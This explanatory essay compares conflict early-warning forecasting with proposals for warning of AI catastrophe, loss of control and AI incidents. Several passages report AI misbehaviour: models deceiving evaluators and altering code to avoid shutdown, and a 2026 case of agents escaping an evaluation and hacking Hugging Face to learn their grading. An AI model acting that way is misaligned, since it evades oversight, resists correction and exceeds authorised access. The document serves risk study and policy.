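# What the limits of conflict forecasting imply for early warning of AI catastrophe

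## How armed conflict is forecast and where the forecasts fail

Conflict forecasting uses records of past violence and data on present conditions to estimate where armed conflict will occur and how many people it will kill. An early-warning system makes these estimates on a fixed schedule, usually monthly, for readers who could act on them, such as foreign ministries, UN agencies and aid organisations. Some researchers now want similar warnings about AI systems that cause serious harm, escape their operators' control or help to destabilise a country. Conflict forecasters have worked on a comparable problem for decades, and many publish and score their forecasts, which makes their failures unusually easy to study.

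### What the systems predict

A forecasting system may predict whether violence will start in a place that was at peace (onset) or continue in a place that already had it (continuation). It may also predict intensity, nearly always as a number of deaths. Onset matters most to anyone who hopes to prevent a war, but it is what the systems predict worst. *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a European Commission workshop, reports that machine-learning models work best in regions that are already unstable and have difficulty predicting new conflicts in previously peaceful societies.

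Many systems have forecast whether deaths will pass some threshold. ViEWS's *Forecasting fatalities* (2022) explains that both high and low thresholds cause problems. A threshold of 500 deaths a month misses low-level conflicts and leaves the model few cases to learn from. A threshold of 25 deaths a year provides plenty of cases, but a minor clash and the Syrian civil war can trigger the same alert. This is one reason the field has moved towards forecasting the number of deaths.

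Forecasters also have to choose a unit of place and time, such as the country-month (one country in one month). For finer detail, researchers divide the map into grid cells of half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude, about 55 by 55 kilometres at the equator. The death counts for both units usually come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which records individual violent events, largely from news reports, so killings that nobody reports are missing from the data. Forecasting systems differ widely in such basic settings, but Rød, Gåsste and Hegre (2024), in *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems*, found that they largely agree on which countries run the highest risk.

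### Inside one system

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) is a project of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. It has published monthly forecasts since July 2018, at first only for Africa. It mainly forecasts state-based conflict, meaning fighting in which at least one side is a government.

The 2022 version of the country model starts from five numbers for each country and month: the deaths in the previous month, the country's population, and three measures of how long ago the country last had a month with at least five deaths, one for each type of violence that UCDP records. Each of these measures equals e^(−t/α), where t is the number of months since the violence and α sets how slowly the measure decays. Every other country model in the system adds to these five numbers. One adds a longer conflict history, in 28 variables. Others add indicators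 of democracy and political exclusion, or development data such as migration, military spending and aid.

One group of models uses data from 3.5 million newspaper articles, which an algorithm sorts into 15 topics. In January 2017, coverage of Burkina Faso was mostly about civilian life and sport. By April, armed conflict was the leading topic, which these models treat as a sign of rising risk. The grid-cell models use more localized conditions, including drought during the growing season, recent protests, and the distance to borders and diamond deposits.

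The team combined these sets of inputs with different algorithms to build 48 country-level models. Some are "hurdle" models, which estimate the probability that anyone dies and the expected number of deaths if someone does, then multiply the two. Estimating them separately makes sense because 87.5% of the country-months between 1990 and 2020 had no deaths, and the factors that start a conflict may differ from those that make it deadly.

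The team then had to choose how much weight to give each model. It trained the models on data from 1990–2012, used them to predict 2013–2016, and searched for the weights that gave the smallest errors in those four years. The search started with 100 random sets of weights, scored them, and recombined the better ones over many generations. The team then retrained the models on data up to 2016 and tested the weighted combination on 2017–2020, years that were not used in the fitting.

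VIEWS forecasts the expected number of deaths for each month from 1 to 36 months ahead. According to PRIO's *VIEWS* page, it also gives the probability that deaths will pass set thresholds. In December 2025, PRIO (2025) published forecast totals for 2026: about 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Palestine and Israel, and 4,300 in Sudan. The Sudan forecast had more than doubled in a month. All three figures were lower than the deaths UCDP had already recorded for 2025 (59,600 in Ukraine). The model allows for the possibility that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza end, and PRIO says its forecasts tend to be conservative.

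PRIO also reports that VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. Wars already under way make this test easier than it sounds.

### Why the 2023/24 challenge asked for distributions

The forecast of 28,300 deaths for Ukraine is a point forecast, a single number for a named outcome by a named date. Such a number can hide what a reader most needs to know, such as a small chance of many deaths. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two forecasts meant to have the same average, and the figures here are slightly corrected so that they do. One country has a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120. Another has a 40% chance of no deaths and a 60% chance of two. Both average 1.2 deaths, but only the first country is at risk of a massacre.

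Single-number forecasts are least informative just before a war. Severe tension can last for years before fighting starts, so the best single forecast of monthly deaths in a tense but peaceful country stays close to zero until the outbreak. A probability distribution, which gives a probability to every possible death toll, can show a small but growing chance of many deaths while peace is still the most likely outcome. PRIO argued to policymakers that it helps to know both that ten deaths are expected next month and that there is a small chance of 1,000.

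In April 2023, the VIEWS team invited other researchers to forecast deaths as distributions. Thirteen teams submitted 24 contributions. Each forecast was a set of sample death tolls, normally 1,000, which together show the estimated probability of each toll. Using data up to April 2024, the teams forecast deaths for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, submitting their forecasts before that period began. They also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data from before that year, because one year provides too little evidence to rank the contributions.

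The challenge's main measure for scoring a probability distribution is the continuous rank probability score. For every possible death toll x, it compares the forecast's probability that the true toll is x or lower with the outcome, which counts as 0 if x is below the true toll and 1 otherwise. The score is the sum of the squared differences, so lower is better. Suppose a confident forecast gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101, while a less confident one gives even odds of no deaths and 120. If nobody dies, the confident forecast scores 0.1² × 101, or 1.01, and the other scores 0.5² × 120, or 30. If 101 people die, the confident forecast scores 0.9² × 101, or 81.81, and the other scores 30 again.

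Over those two months, the nervous forecast scores better, averaging 30 against the confident forecast's 41.41. But real data contain far more quiet months than violent ones. If 87% of months had no deaths and the rest each had 101, the confident forecast would average about 11.5 and score much better than the nervous one. The rarity of violence therefore affects how forecasts are scored as well as how they are made.

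### Calibration, precision and recall

Judging a warning system requires three more terms, which are quickest to explain with an invented example. Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 country-months at peace a probability that conflict will break out.

| Forecast probability of an outbreak | Country-months | Outbreaks that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9 |
| 10% | 80 | 8 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 |
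| All | 1,000 | 27 |

The system is perfectly calibrated. Events to which it gave a 10% chance happened 10% of the time, and the forecast and actual rates also match in the other rows. But a forecast of 2.7% for every country in every month would also be calibrated, and nobody could use it. Forecasters therefore also want sharpness, meaning forecasts that predict a narrow range of outcomes.

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of outbreaks for which there was an alarm. If the operators sound the alarm only when the forecast risk reaches 50%, they raise 20 alarms and 10 are right, so precision is 50%. They catch 10 of the 27 outbreaks, a recall of 37%. If they lower the threshold to 10%, recall rises to 67% but precision falls to 18%. The remaining nine outbreaks all occur in places that looked safe, and the operators could catch them only by sounding the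 alarm everywhere. Someone who never sounded the alarm would be right 97.3% of the time.

Real forecasting systems have the same problems. According to *The geometry of conflict* (2026), VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 grid cells on the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, but only seven cells reached that level. Even if all seven were among the 19, only 37% of these forecasts were correct. Slides by VIEWS on an early version of its model give a rough picture of calibration at the country level. Where the model forecast 30 to 100 deaths over the next twelve months, 90% of countries had between 30 and 200. Where it forecast 3 to 10, half had at least one death. On the same slide, VIEWS acknowledges, "We underpredict onset cases".

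### Five limits

Onset is so hard to forecast for several reasons, one of which is that there are few events. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026), an entry in the challenge, reports that fewer than 0.4% of grid cells in Africa and the Middle East have any deaths in an average month. The base rate, which is how often an event occurs in a defined class of cases, is so low that a model has very little to learn from.

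Structural indicators, such as poverty or the exclusion of an ethnic group from power, are slowly changing conditions that make conflict more likely but do not determine when it starts. A trigger is the particular event that turns such a risky condition into a crisis. Outcomes can differ greatly between very similar places, and current systems are much better at finding where the risk lies than at predicting when violence will break out.

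A persistence baseline is the forecast that the next period will be like the last one. It is often right, and most entries in VIEWS's previous competition scored worse than a forecast of no change. But it misses every new war because it never predicts change.

Death tolls also have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large events make up much of the total harm. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) reports that 77 countries had at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025, with 57,166 deaths in Ukraine alone. A model can therefore forecast dozens of small conflicts correctly and still get the total badly wrong by misjudging one large war.

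Finally, a sound warning can be recorded as a false alarm if diplomats act on it and prevent the war. A model later trained on that record may underestimate the risk in similar cases. It is hard to say how often this happens. Schvitz and colleagues describe policy responses as often reactive, with a persistent gap between warning and action, so many warnings may not have led to action in time to prevent a war.

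### Three kinds of AI event

The phrase "AI catastrophe" covers events too different for a single forecast.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. For example, a hospital's triage software might mark a patient with a heart attack as fit to go home, and the patient dies. If a nurse spots the mistake in time, the event is a near miss, meaning that it could have caused serious harm but did not. A near miss may still count as an incident. Databases and laws define incidents differently, so their counts for the same year may differ.

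A loss-of-control episode is an event in which an AI system acts outside its authorised limits and its operators do not prevent or promptly stop it. For example, a company might ask an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to tidy up a test database. The agent finds a password for the live system and deletes customer records there overnight, and nobody notices until morning. This episode is also an AI incident because it caused harm. If the agent had only read the records, there might have been no harm to report, and a database of harms might not include the episode.

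AI-driven instability is unrest, conflict or institutional breakdown that AI helps cause. An example would be riots after the spread of an AI-generated recording in which an election official seems to admit to fraud. Of the three targets, this is the closest to what conflict forecasters already predict. If people died in fighting that followed, UCDP could count the deaths much as it counts others. The new difficulty is judging how much the recording contributed in a country that may have been tense for years.

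### Where the comparison could break down

Researchers can't rerun the spring of 1994 in Rwanda with one factor changed, but AI developers can do something similar with their own systems. They can put the same model through the same simulated situation a thousand times, change one instruction, and run the whole set again. This could greatly reduce the shortage of events to study for failures that show up in such tests. It is unclear how far the results apply to real use, because testers can only simulate situations they have thought of.

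The speed of AI development, however, makes past data less useful for forecasting. VIEWS trains on data from 1990 onwards, which assumes that civil wars in the 1990s can help predict those of today. That assumption is shaky even for wars, and Mittermaier and colleagues list geopolitical shifts among the things that can make old patterns useless. AI capability changes much faster than a country's institutions or income, so incident records from a few years ago may describe systems that hardly anyone still uses, doing far simpler tasks than people now give AI. The obvious simple forecast may then be a trend baseline, which assumes that recent growth will continue at the same rate, but it is much less clear how long a trend will hold than how long a war will last.

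*Introducing a Global Dataset on Conflict Forecasts and News Topics*, by Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, describes conflictforecast.org, a website that covers more than 170 countries. With that many countries, a forecasting model can learn by comparing those that slid into war with similar ones that did not. Only a few companies build the leading AI systems, which leaves little room for that kind of comparison, and one company's decision to release an AI model or hold it back can change the risk for everyone. But a regulator could watch a few companies far more closely than any analyst can watch 170 countries, and could demand records of a kind that governments on the edge of war do not hand over.

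## Three views on early warning of AI catastrophe

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years above 10%. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, lists the estimate among the events behind a new wave of public alarm. When a conflict forecaster gives a probability for a country, readers can check how well calibrated the forecaster's earlier probabilities were. Nobody can do that for extinction, and researchers disagree about what this implies for early warning. Some would keep such estimates out of policy and make society harder to damage. Others would monitor how AI systems behave and prepare to intervene, without trying to predict when a catastrophe will happen. Forecasting researchers would rather collect more estimates and require people to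 explain them.

### Nobody can forecast catastrophe well enough to guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk. Someone who publishes odds on a horse race need not explain them, because anyone can refuse the bet, but people can't refuse a law. In their view, a state that restricts the open release of AI models has to justify this to those who lose by it, and it should not limit their freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The government therefore needs an estimate that would convince a sceptic before using it to support a burdensome policy.

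One way to convince a sceptic is inductive estimation, which means counting similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

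A forecaster without past cases might still deduce a probability from a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how impacts become rarer as their energy rises, so they can estimate the frequency of collisions larger than any on record. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable model of either. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates rest on far less certain assumptions and don't address whether people could control such AI.

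That leaves personal judgement, or subjective estimation. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on other questions) gave 0.38%. Months of argument changed few minds. Narayanan and Kapoor think a good record can't settle the matter, because skill at predicting elections would not make anyone believe the same forecaster about an alien landing.

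They add a statistical argument about rare events. Suppose one forecaster knows and reports the true probability of every event, while another also knows it but never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only 1% of questions. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Under this score, if ε is the 1% floor, the average gap between the two is of order ε on those questions and of order ε² over all questions. Because luck also affects scores, it takes about 1/ε⁴ questions, or 100 million, to detect a gap that small. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it takes about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

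These totals are large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. A tournament on rare events could reveal that someone habitually says 1% when the true probability is far lower. It could not show whether they do the same when forecasting AI, so the lack of a reference class is a stronger objection than the number of questions needed.

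Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025) calls this approach resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. This could mean paying people to find software flaws in hospitals and power grids, or screening orders for synthetic DNA. They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, 2026) argues that nonproliferation gains a few months at most, because freely downloadable models soon catch up with the leading ones. They admit that resilience needs many agencies to work together, which the US government does badly.

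In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and that they underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. But they still regard such incidents mainly as security failures, and they want separate defences against specific dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They think that summer's events support their "continuity hypothesis", since the misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm.

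Narayanan and Kapoor have never objected to early warning itself. The 2024 essay endorses forecasts of AI milestones, on which forecasters can build a track record, and *AI as Normal Technology* recommends early-warning systems. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say resilience "must become central". They also plan to measure how far AI can automate AI research, partly to get early warnings.

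### Watch conditions instead of dates

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose what an early-warning system should watch. They define loss of control as a situation in which an AI system has gone beyond its authorised limits and its operators can no longer prevent or contain the results. This is worse than most episodes described as loss of control, which operators can still end, even if late.

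In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Tkeshelashvili argues that people would lose control of AI gradually. A model might withhold information, later mislead its operators and eventually act against their intentions, while seeming normal most of the time. Researchers have already seen models deceive evaluators and modify code to avoid shutdown. Similar behaviour has appeared in products, where people often dismiss it as a glitch. If people do lose control this way, governments need to notice how far the process has gone while they can still reverse it, but they don't need to know the date of a disaster.

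*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, applies to AI a method that intelligence agencies call Indications and Warning. An analyst who fears an invasion might list beforehand the steps an invader would have to take, such as moving fuel and field hospitals to the border, and then look for each one. For AI, the institute separates indicators, which are behaviours that would be worrying if they appeared, such as deception or scheming, from indications, which are documented evidence that they have appeared. It then sorts the evidence into five warning levels.

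| Level | What observers have found |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | A serious problem, perhaps with several signals at once, that people can still reverse |
| 4 | Signs that people may be losing the ability to reverse it, such as active concealment or a system working against its safeguards |

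In August 2026 the institute rated that summer's incidents at Level 2. The scale is for policymakers, who need to know when to ask questions and when to intervene but can't be expected to follow the technical detail.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argue in the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that preparation has to come early, because containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. Yet developers and governments have not agreed on which warning signs matter most, and they have no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. The report recommends shared detection criteria, protection for whistleblowers and regular emergency exercises at AI companies. It also recommends that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents. Gruetzemacher (2026),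 in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, criticises existing work for dealing almost entirely with prevention. The first step in his framework is to determine whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

IST's indicators are things AI systems do, unlike structural indicators such as poverty. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the structural idea. The report, written for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, examines long-term developments that could lead society into a "state of vulnerability" to loss of control.

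In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), the director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025 argues for acting on warning signs before the evidence is complete. The former director recalls that US agencies held many separate clues before the September 11 attacks, and that engineers had warned about the space shuttle Challenger's seals in cold weather. The former director proposes that a council of AI companies and security officials meet weekly to examine incidents and near misses, work out the most dangerous plausible explanation, and send its assessment to one White House official with the power to order further tests or an emergency response.

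People remember the warnings in those historical cases because the cases all ended in disaster. Similar warnings that were not followed by disaster are much harder to count. The examples therefore suggest that recall, as the term is used in conflict forecasting, could have been better, but they give no evidence about precision. A council that met every week to imagine the worst might raise many false alarms.

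The people monitoring AI systems can also miss problems. Somani and colleagues point out that models may behave differently in tests than in real use, and that people can modify open models where no one is monitoring them. OpenAI took several days to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### Put numbers on it

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, thinks officials already rely on forecasts without stating them. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he says that debates on AI policy often assume the risk is big enough to matter, but hardly anyone says how big. Published estimates give people something definite to disagree with, so a reader who thinks the experts are far too worried can say so and point to the argument they missed.

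Karger compares this with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has regularly collected predictions of inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. Repeated surveys about extinction would show how beliefs change, even if the numbers were wrong. He accepts that they may be wrong, because researchers don't yet know how to elicit good forecasts of very unlikely events. The comparison is also limited because economists soon find out what inflation was and can correct themselves, whereas a forecast of extinction by 2100 may go uncorrected for decades.

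One of the institute's later studies brought together 22 people, some very concerned about AI and some sceptical. The concerned group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. After 50 to 100 hours of work each, they had barely moved closer. But both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The concerned group gave this an 88% chance, and the sceptics gave it 90%. Over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of extinction or a similarly terrible outcome, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was about when AI would become dangerous, which would have been hard to see if they had only called themselves worried or unworried instead of giving probabilities.

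The researchers looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups' estimates closer, but the best single question was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. The sceptics' risk estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator found that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown, though they gave such a finding only about a 1% chance. IST wants to watch for similar behaviour, so conditional forecasts could help it choose signs that would persuade people who are not yet worried.

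Other researchers try to make such estimates firmer by starting from a prior, meaning a probability assigned before considering the details of the case. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, based one on historical death tolls in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He counted 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which implies a chance of about 2% a year. The frequency of these events falls roughly in proportion to their size, so one that kills 10% of humanity should be about a tenth as common, with a chance of 0.2% a year, or 5% over 25 years.

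All 11 were wars, famines or epidemics. Steinhardt notes that many new technologies have appeared without causing a catastrophe on this scale, which should lower the estimate for AI. But AI systems can copy themselves like a pathogen and may coordinate like an army. He expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5%, so only a third of the total comes from history, and the rest is the kind of judgement that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

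Zach Freitas-Groff searched more widely for reference classes in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, which considers artificial general intelligence (AGI) more capable than humans. His reference classes give very different chances of extinction over fifty years.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species wiped out by a newly intelligent species | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
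| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.9% |
| Existing AI systems | 0% | 0.104% | 0.07% |

No invention has yet caused human extinction, so a simple count would give a risk of zero in the row for inventions. Freitas-Groff instead uses a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which in effect adds half an extinction and half a survival to the record. After n harmless inventions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5/(n + 1). This is about 6% if seven earlier inventions looked threatening and 0.6% if 81 did, so the estimate depends heavily on which inventions someone thinks looked threatening at the time.

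He combines the classes in different ways and gets priors for extinction by 2070 that range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He estimates that AI would control between 5% and 60% of humanity's current resources.

Critics call this kind of exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep choosing the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. A very high estimate, for example, relies on the comparison with what humans did to other animals. A government can't use a range this wide to decide how much to spend, but the range is a reason to doubt anyone who calls the risk either negligible or nearly certain.

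### The warning shot that may not come

Many people expect a warning shot, meaning a smaller disaster that would frighten governments into preventing a worse one. Some advocates of a halt to superintelligence research argue that such a disaster might never happen, or might happen without having this effect. To work, it would have to happen while governments could still act, and be shocking enough to change minds. People would also have to blame AI for it, and respond by restraining AI development instead of speeding it up.

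A pandemic engineered with AI's help would be shocking, but investigators might never trace it to AI, just as scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Governments might also respond by funding more AI for vaccine research. After a large cyberattack, companies would probably buy AI tools to defend themselves, and a striking success for military AI would make other armies want it. People may get used to smaller incidents that arrive one after another. Those who make this argument conclude that governments should act on the evidence they already have.

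The events of 2026 give this argument some support. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI did not disclose this until the end of July, and the public learned in August that the situation was worse than the company had first implied. A similar delay with more capable agents could leave no time to respond. Kapoor and Narayanan find the same summer more reassuring, because the agents had done little damage when the public found out and the reaction was fierce. However, public anger does not guarantee that governments or companies will change course. Rules agreed in advance, such as the escalation thresholds RAND found missing, would make a response depend less on that anger.

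### Where the views part

The three views give different answers to five questions that conflict forecasters also face.

1. Are there enough events to learn from? Narayanan and Kapoor think there are none that could support a probability of extinction. IST hopes to learn from test results and minor incidents, while Steinhardt and Freitas-Groff borrow cases from other parts of history.
2. Does the recent past predict the near future? IST's warning levels are most useful if dangerous behaviour gets worse in steps. The continuity hypothesis also depends on trouble showing itself before it becomes severe. A sudden jump in what AI can do would be a problem for both.
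3. Can anyone foresee the trigger? Monitoring conditions avoids the need to predict a date, but an emergency plan still has to specify what would set it off.
4. What do small incidents say about very large ones? Steinhardt extends a pattern in past death tolls to larger disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of reasoning for asteroids and reject it for AI.
5. What happens when a warning changes the outcome? A 10% forecast might assume that governments will respond to the danger, or that they won't, and readers need to know which.

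The answers also affect the choice of tool: whether a government should rely on structural indicators, point forecasts or some combination of the two.

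## Whether there are enough events to learn from

Suppose an early-warning system covers 10,000 cases, each a country or AI company observed for one year, and a serious event occurs in 1% of them. The system has 90% sensitivity (also called recall), so it raises an alarm before 90% of the events. It also has 90% specificity, so it raises no alarm in 90% of the cases without a serious event.

| | Event follows | No event follows | Total |
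|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| No alarm | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, or about 8%, are right. The system errs at the same rate in both columns, but there are 99 times as many quiet cases, so false alarms far outnumber true ones. With a base rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of alarms would be right. For half the alarms to be right at a base rate of 1%, the specificity would have to rise to 99.1%.

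An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. When this one goes off, the estimated risk rises from 1% to 8%, and when it doesn't, the risk falls to about 0.1%. If responding to the alarm always prevented the event, it would be worth doing whenever it cost less than 8% of the damage the event would cause. Sending inspectors to an AI company would probably cost less than that, but shutting down its models for six months might not.

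Conflict researchers have the same problem when they try to predict onsets. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller (2021) identifies the low baseline risk in previously peaceful countries as a key obstacle and uses more than four million newspaper articles to try to overcome it. He then feeds the forecasts into a model in which a decision maker chooses how many interventions to make to minimize the combined cost of conflict and intervention.

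The discussion so far assumes that sensitivity is known to be 90%, but estimating it precisely requires many past events. If a system caught nine of the last ten events, its true sensitivity could be between 55% and nearly 100%, at the 95% confidence level. If it caught 90 of the last 100, the range would narrow to between 82% and 95%. At a base rate of 1% a year, ten events take about 1,000 case-years to accumulate, which is about six years of data on 170 countries or 200 years of data on five AI companies.

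### What a quiet record can rule out

Nobody has yet recorded an AI catastrophe, which is some evidence that the risk is low, but less than it seems. If events happen independently at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). After ten years without an event, the upper limit on λ at 95% confidence is the rate that would give a 5% chance of seeing none. Solving e^(−10λ) = 0.05 puts that limit at about 0.3 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one event in the next year is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%.

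Ten quiet years therefore can't rule out a one-in-four chance of an event next year. They don't show that the chance is anywhere near that high, since a rate of zero would fit the record even better. Lowering the upper limit to 1% a year would take about 300 quiet years.

The assumption of a constant rate is especially doubtful for AI. Suppose people run twice as many AI agents each year, and every run carries the same tiny risk. The eleventh year will contain about as many runs as the first ten put together. Ten years without an event would be compatible with a risk that produces an average of up to three events in the eleventh year, and at an average of three, the chance of at least one is 95%. The chance of an event depends on exposure, the amount of activity in which one could occur, and the number of years is a poor measure of exposure.

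Developers can run many tests quickly. If an agent completes 3,000 simulated runs without breaching its limits, the breach rate in runs of that kind is probably below 1 in 1,000. But if customers start a million runs a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean 1,000 breaches a day. To show that there would probably be no more than one a day, developers would need about three million test runs without a breach, and those runs would have to resemble what customers do.

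Scarce data also limit the choice of forecasting method. In *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2025) tried to forecast how often people would mention or exploit particular software flaws. A standard time-series model usually needs 50 to 100 observations, but they often had only 10 to 30 days of data per flaw. The model sometimes predicted a negative number of sightings, and its uncertainty ranges could span several orders of magnitude. For very short records, they recommend methods as simple as a rolling average. Time-series models can do better with the total across all flaws, which suggests that the number of AI incidents worldwide would be easier to forecast than whether one company's agents will escape.

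### What a count of incidents leaves out

AI incidents are much more common than AI catastrophes, and there appear to be plenty to learn from. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Members of the public submit the cases, which are drawn mainly from news reports.

However, the databases don't all count the same thing. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares their definitions. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm and near harm, while the OECD's monitor requires actual harm. A third database, AIAAIC, includes events that could cause harm, provided they become public. If a nurse catches a mistake by triage software before it hurts the patient, the AI Incident Database could include it but the OECD's monitor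 could not. It is also unclear when a repeated failure becomes a new incident, so a faulty update that reaches 400 hospitals might count once or 400 times.

Even with one definition, the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents reported

Only the middle term measures how dangerous the activity is. If self-driving cars crash 10 times in a million miles one year and 20 times in four million miles the next, the count has doubled but the risk per mile has halved. If journalists also start covering a larger share of crashes, the count will rise further with no change in safety. A rise in reports of AI agents scheming against their users could likewise come from wider use, more reporting or a greater tendency to scheme.

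Abraham and colleagues look for a solution in public health, where reports are also late and incomplete. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments used broad phases such as "acceleration" and "decline" when they had no reliable case counts. The equivalent for AI has six phases, and the last column of the table shows how many months of the self-driving record, from July 2014 to February 2025, fell into each.

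| Phase | Meaning | Months |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No recorded incidents, perhaps because nobody detected them | 73 |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents at a very low rate | 0 |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use of the technology | 16 |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate settles at a high level | 13 |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but less often and with less harm | 26 |
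| Rare, mitigated | Controls keep incidents infrequent and mild | 0 |

To assign each month a phase, Abraham and colleagues first estimate when the incidents happened, since reports of self-driving incidents arrived 170 days late on average. They then adjust for exposure and media attention where data allow, and classify the month by the level of risk and whether it is rising. No month in the table qualified as "rare occurrence", the phase an early-warning system most needs to recognise. They acknowledge that the six phases collapse into four because the record is so sparse.

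### Checking the news against crash reports

Self-driving cars are unusual in having both a news-based record of incidents and a more complete one. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous mileage each year, and penalizes those that don't. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. The database had 75 such incidents, covered by 565 media reports, and none in 57% of months.

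The monthly counts in the two records barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.123 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). Slow reporting doesn't explain this, because shifting one series by up to six months never raised the correlation above 0.199, which was still not statistically significant. When the researchers sorted both records into phases, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

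That last comparison slightly understates how well the database matches the collision reports. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months compared, and those months could not match because the collision reports had no months of "no evidenced occurrence". In the remaining months the phases matched about a third of the time, compared with about a fifth expected by chance. This is still far too weak to act on. An algorithm that looks for lasting shifts found five in the collision reports and three in the database, but only two coincided. The shifts in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023 appeared only in the collision reports.

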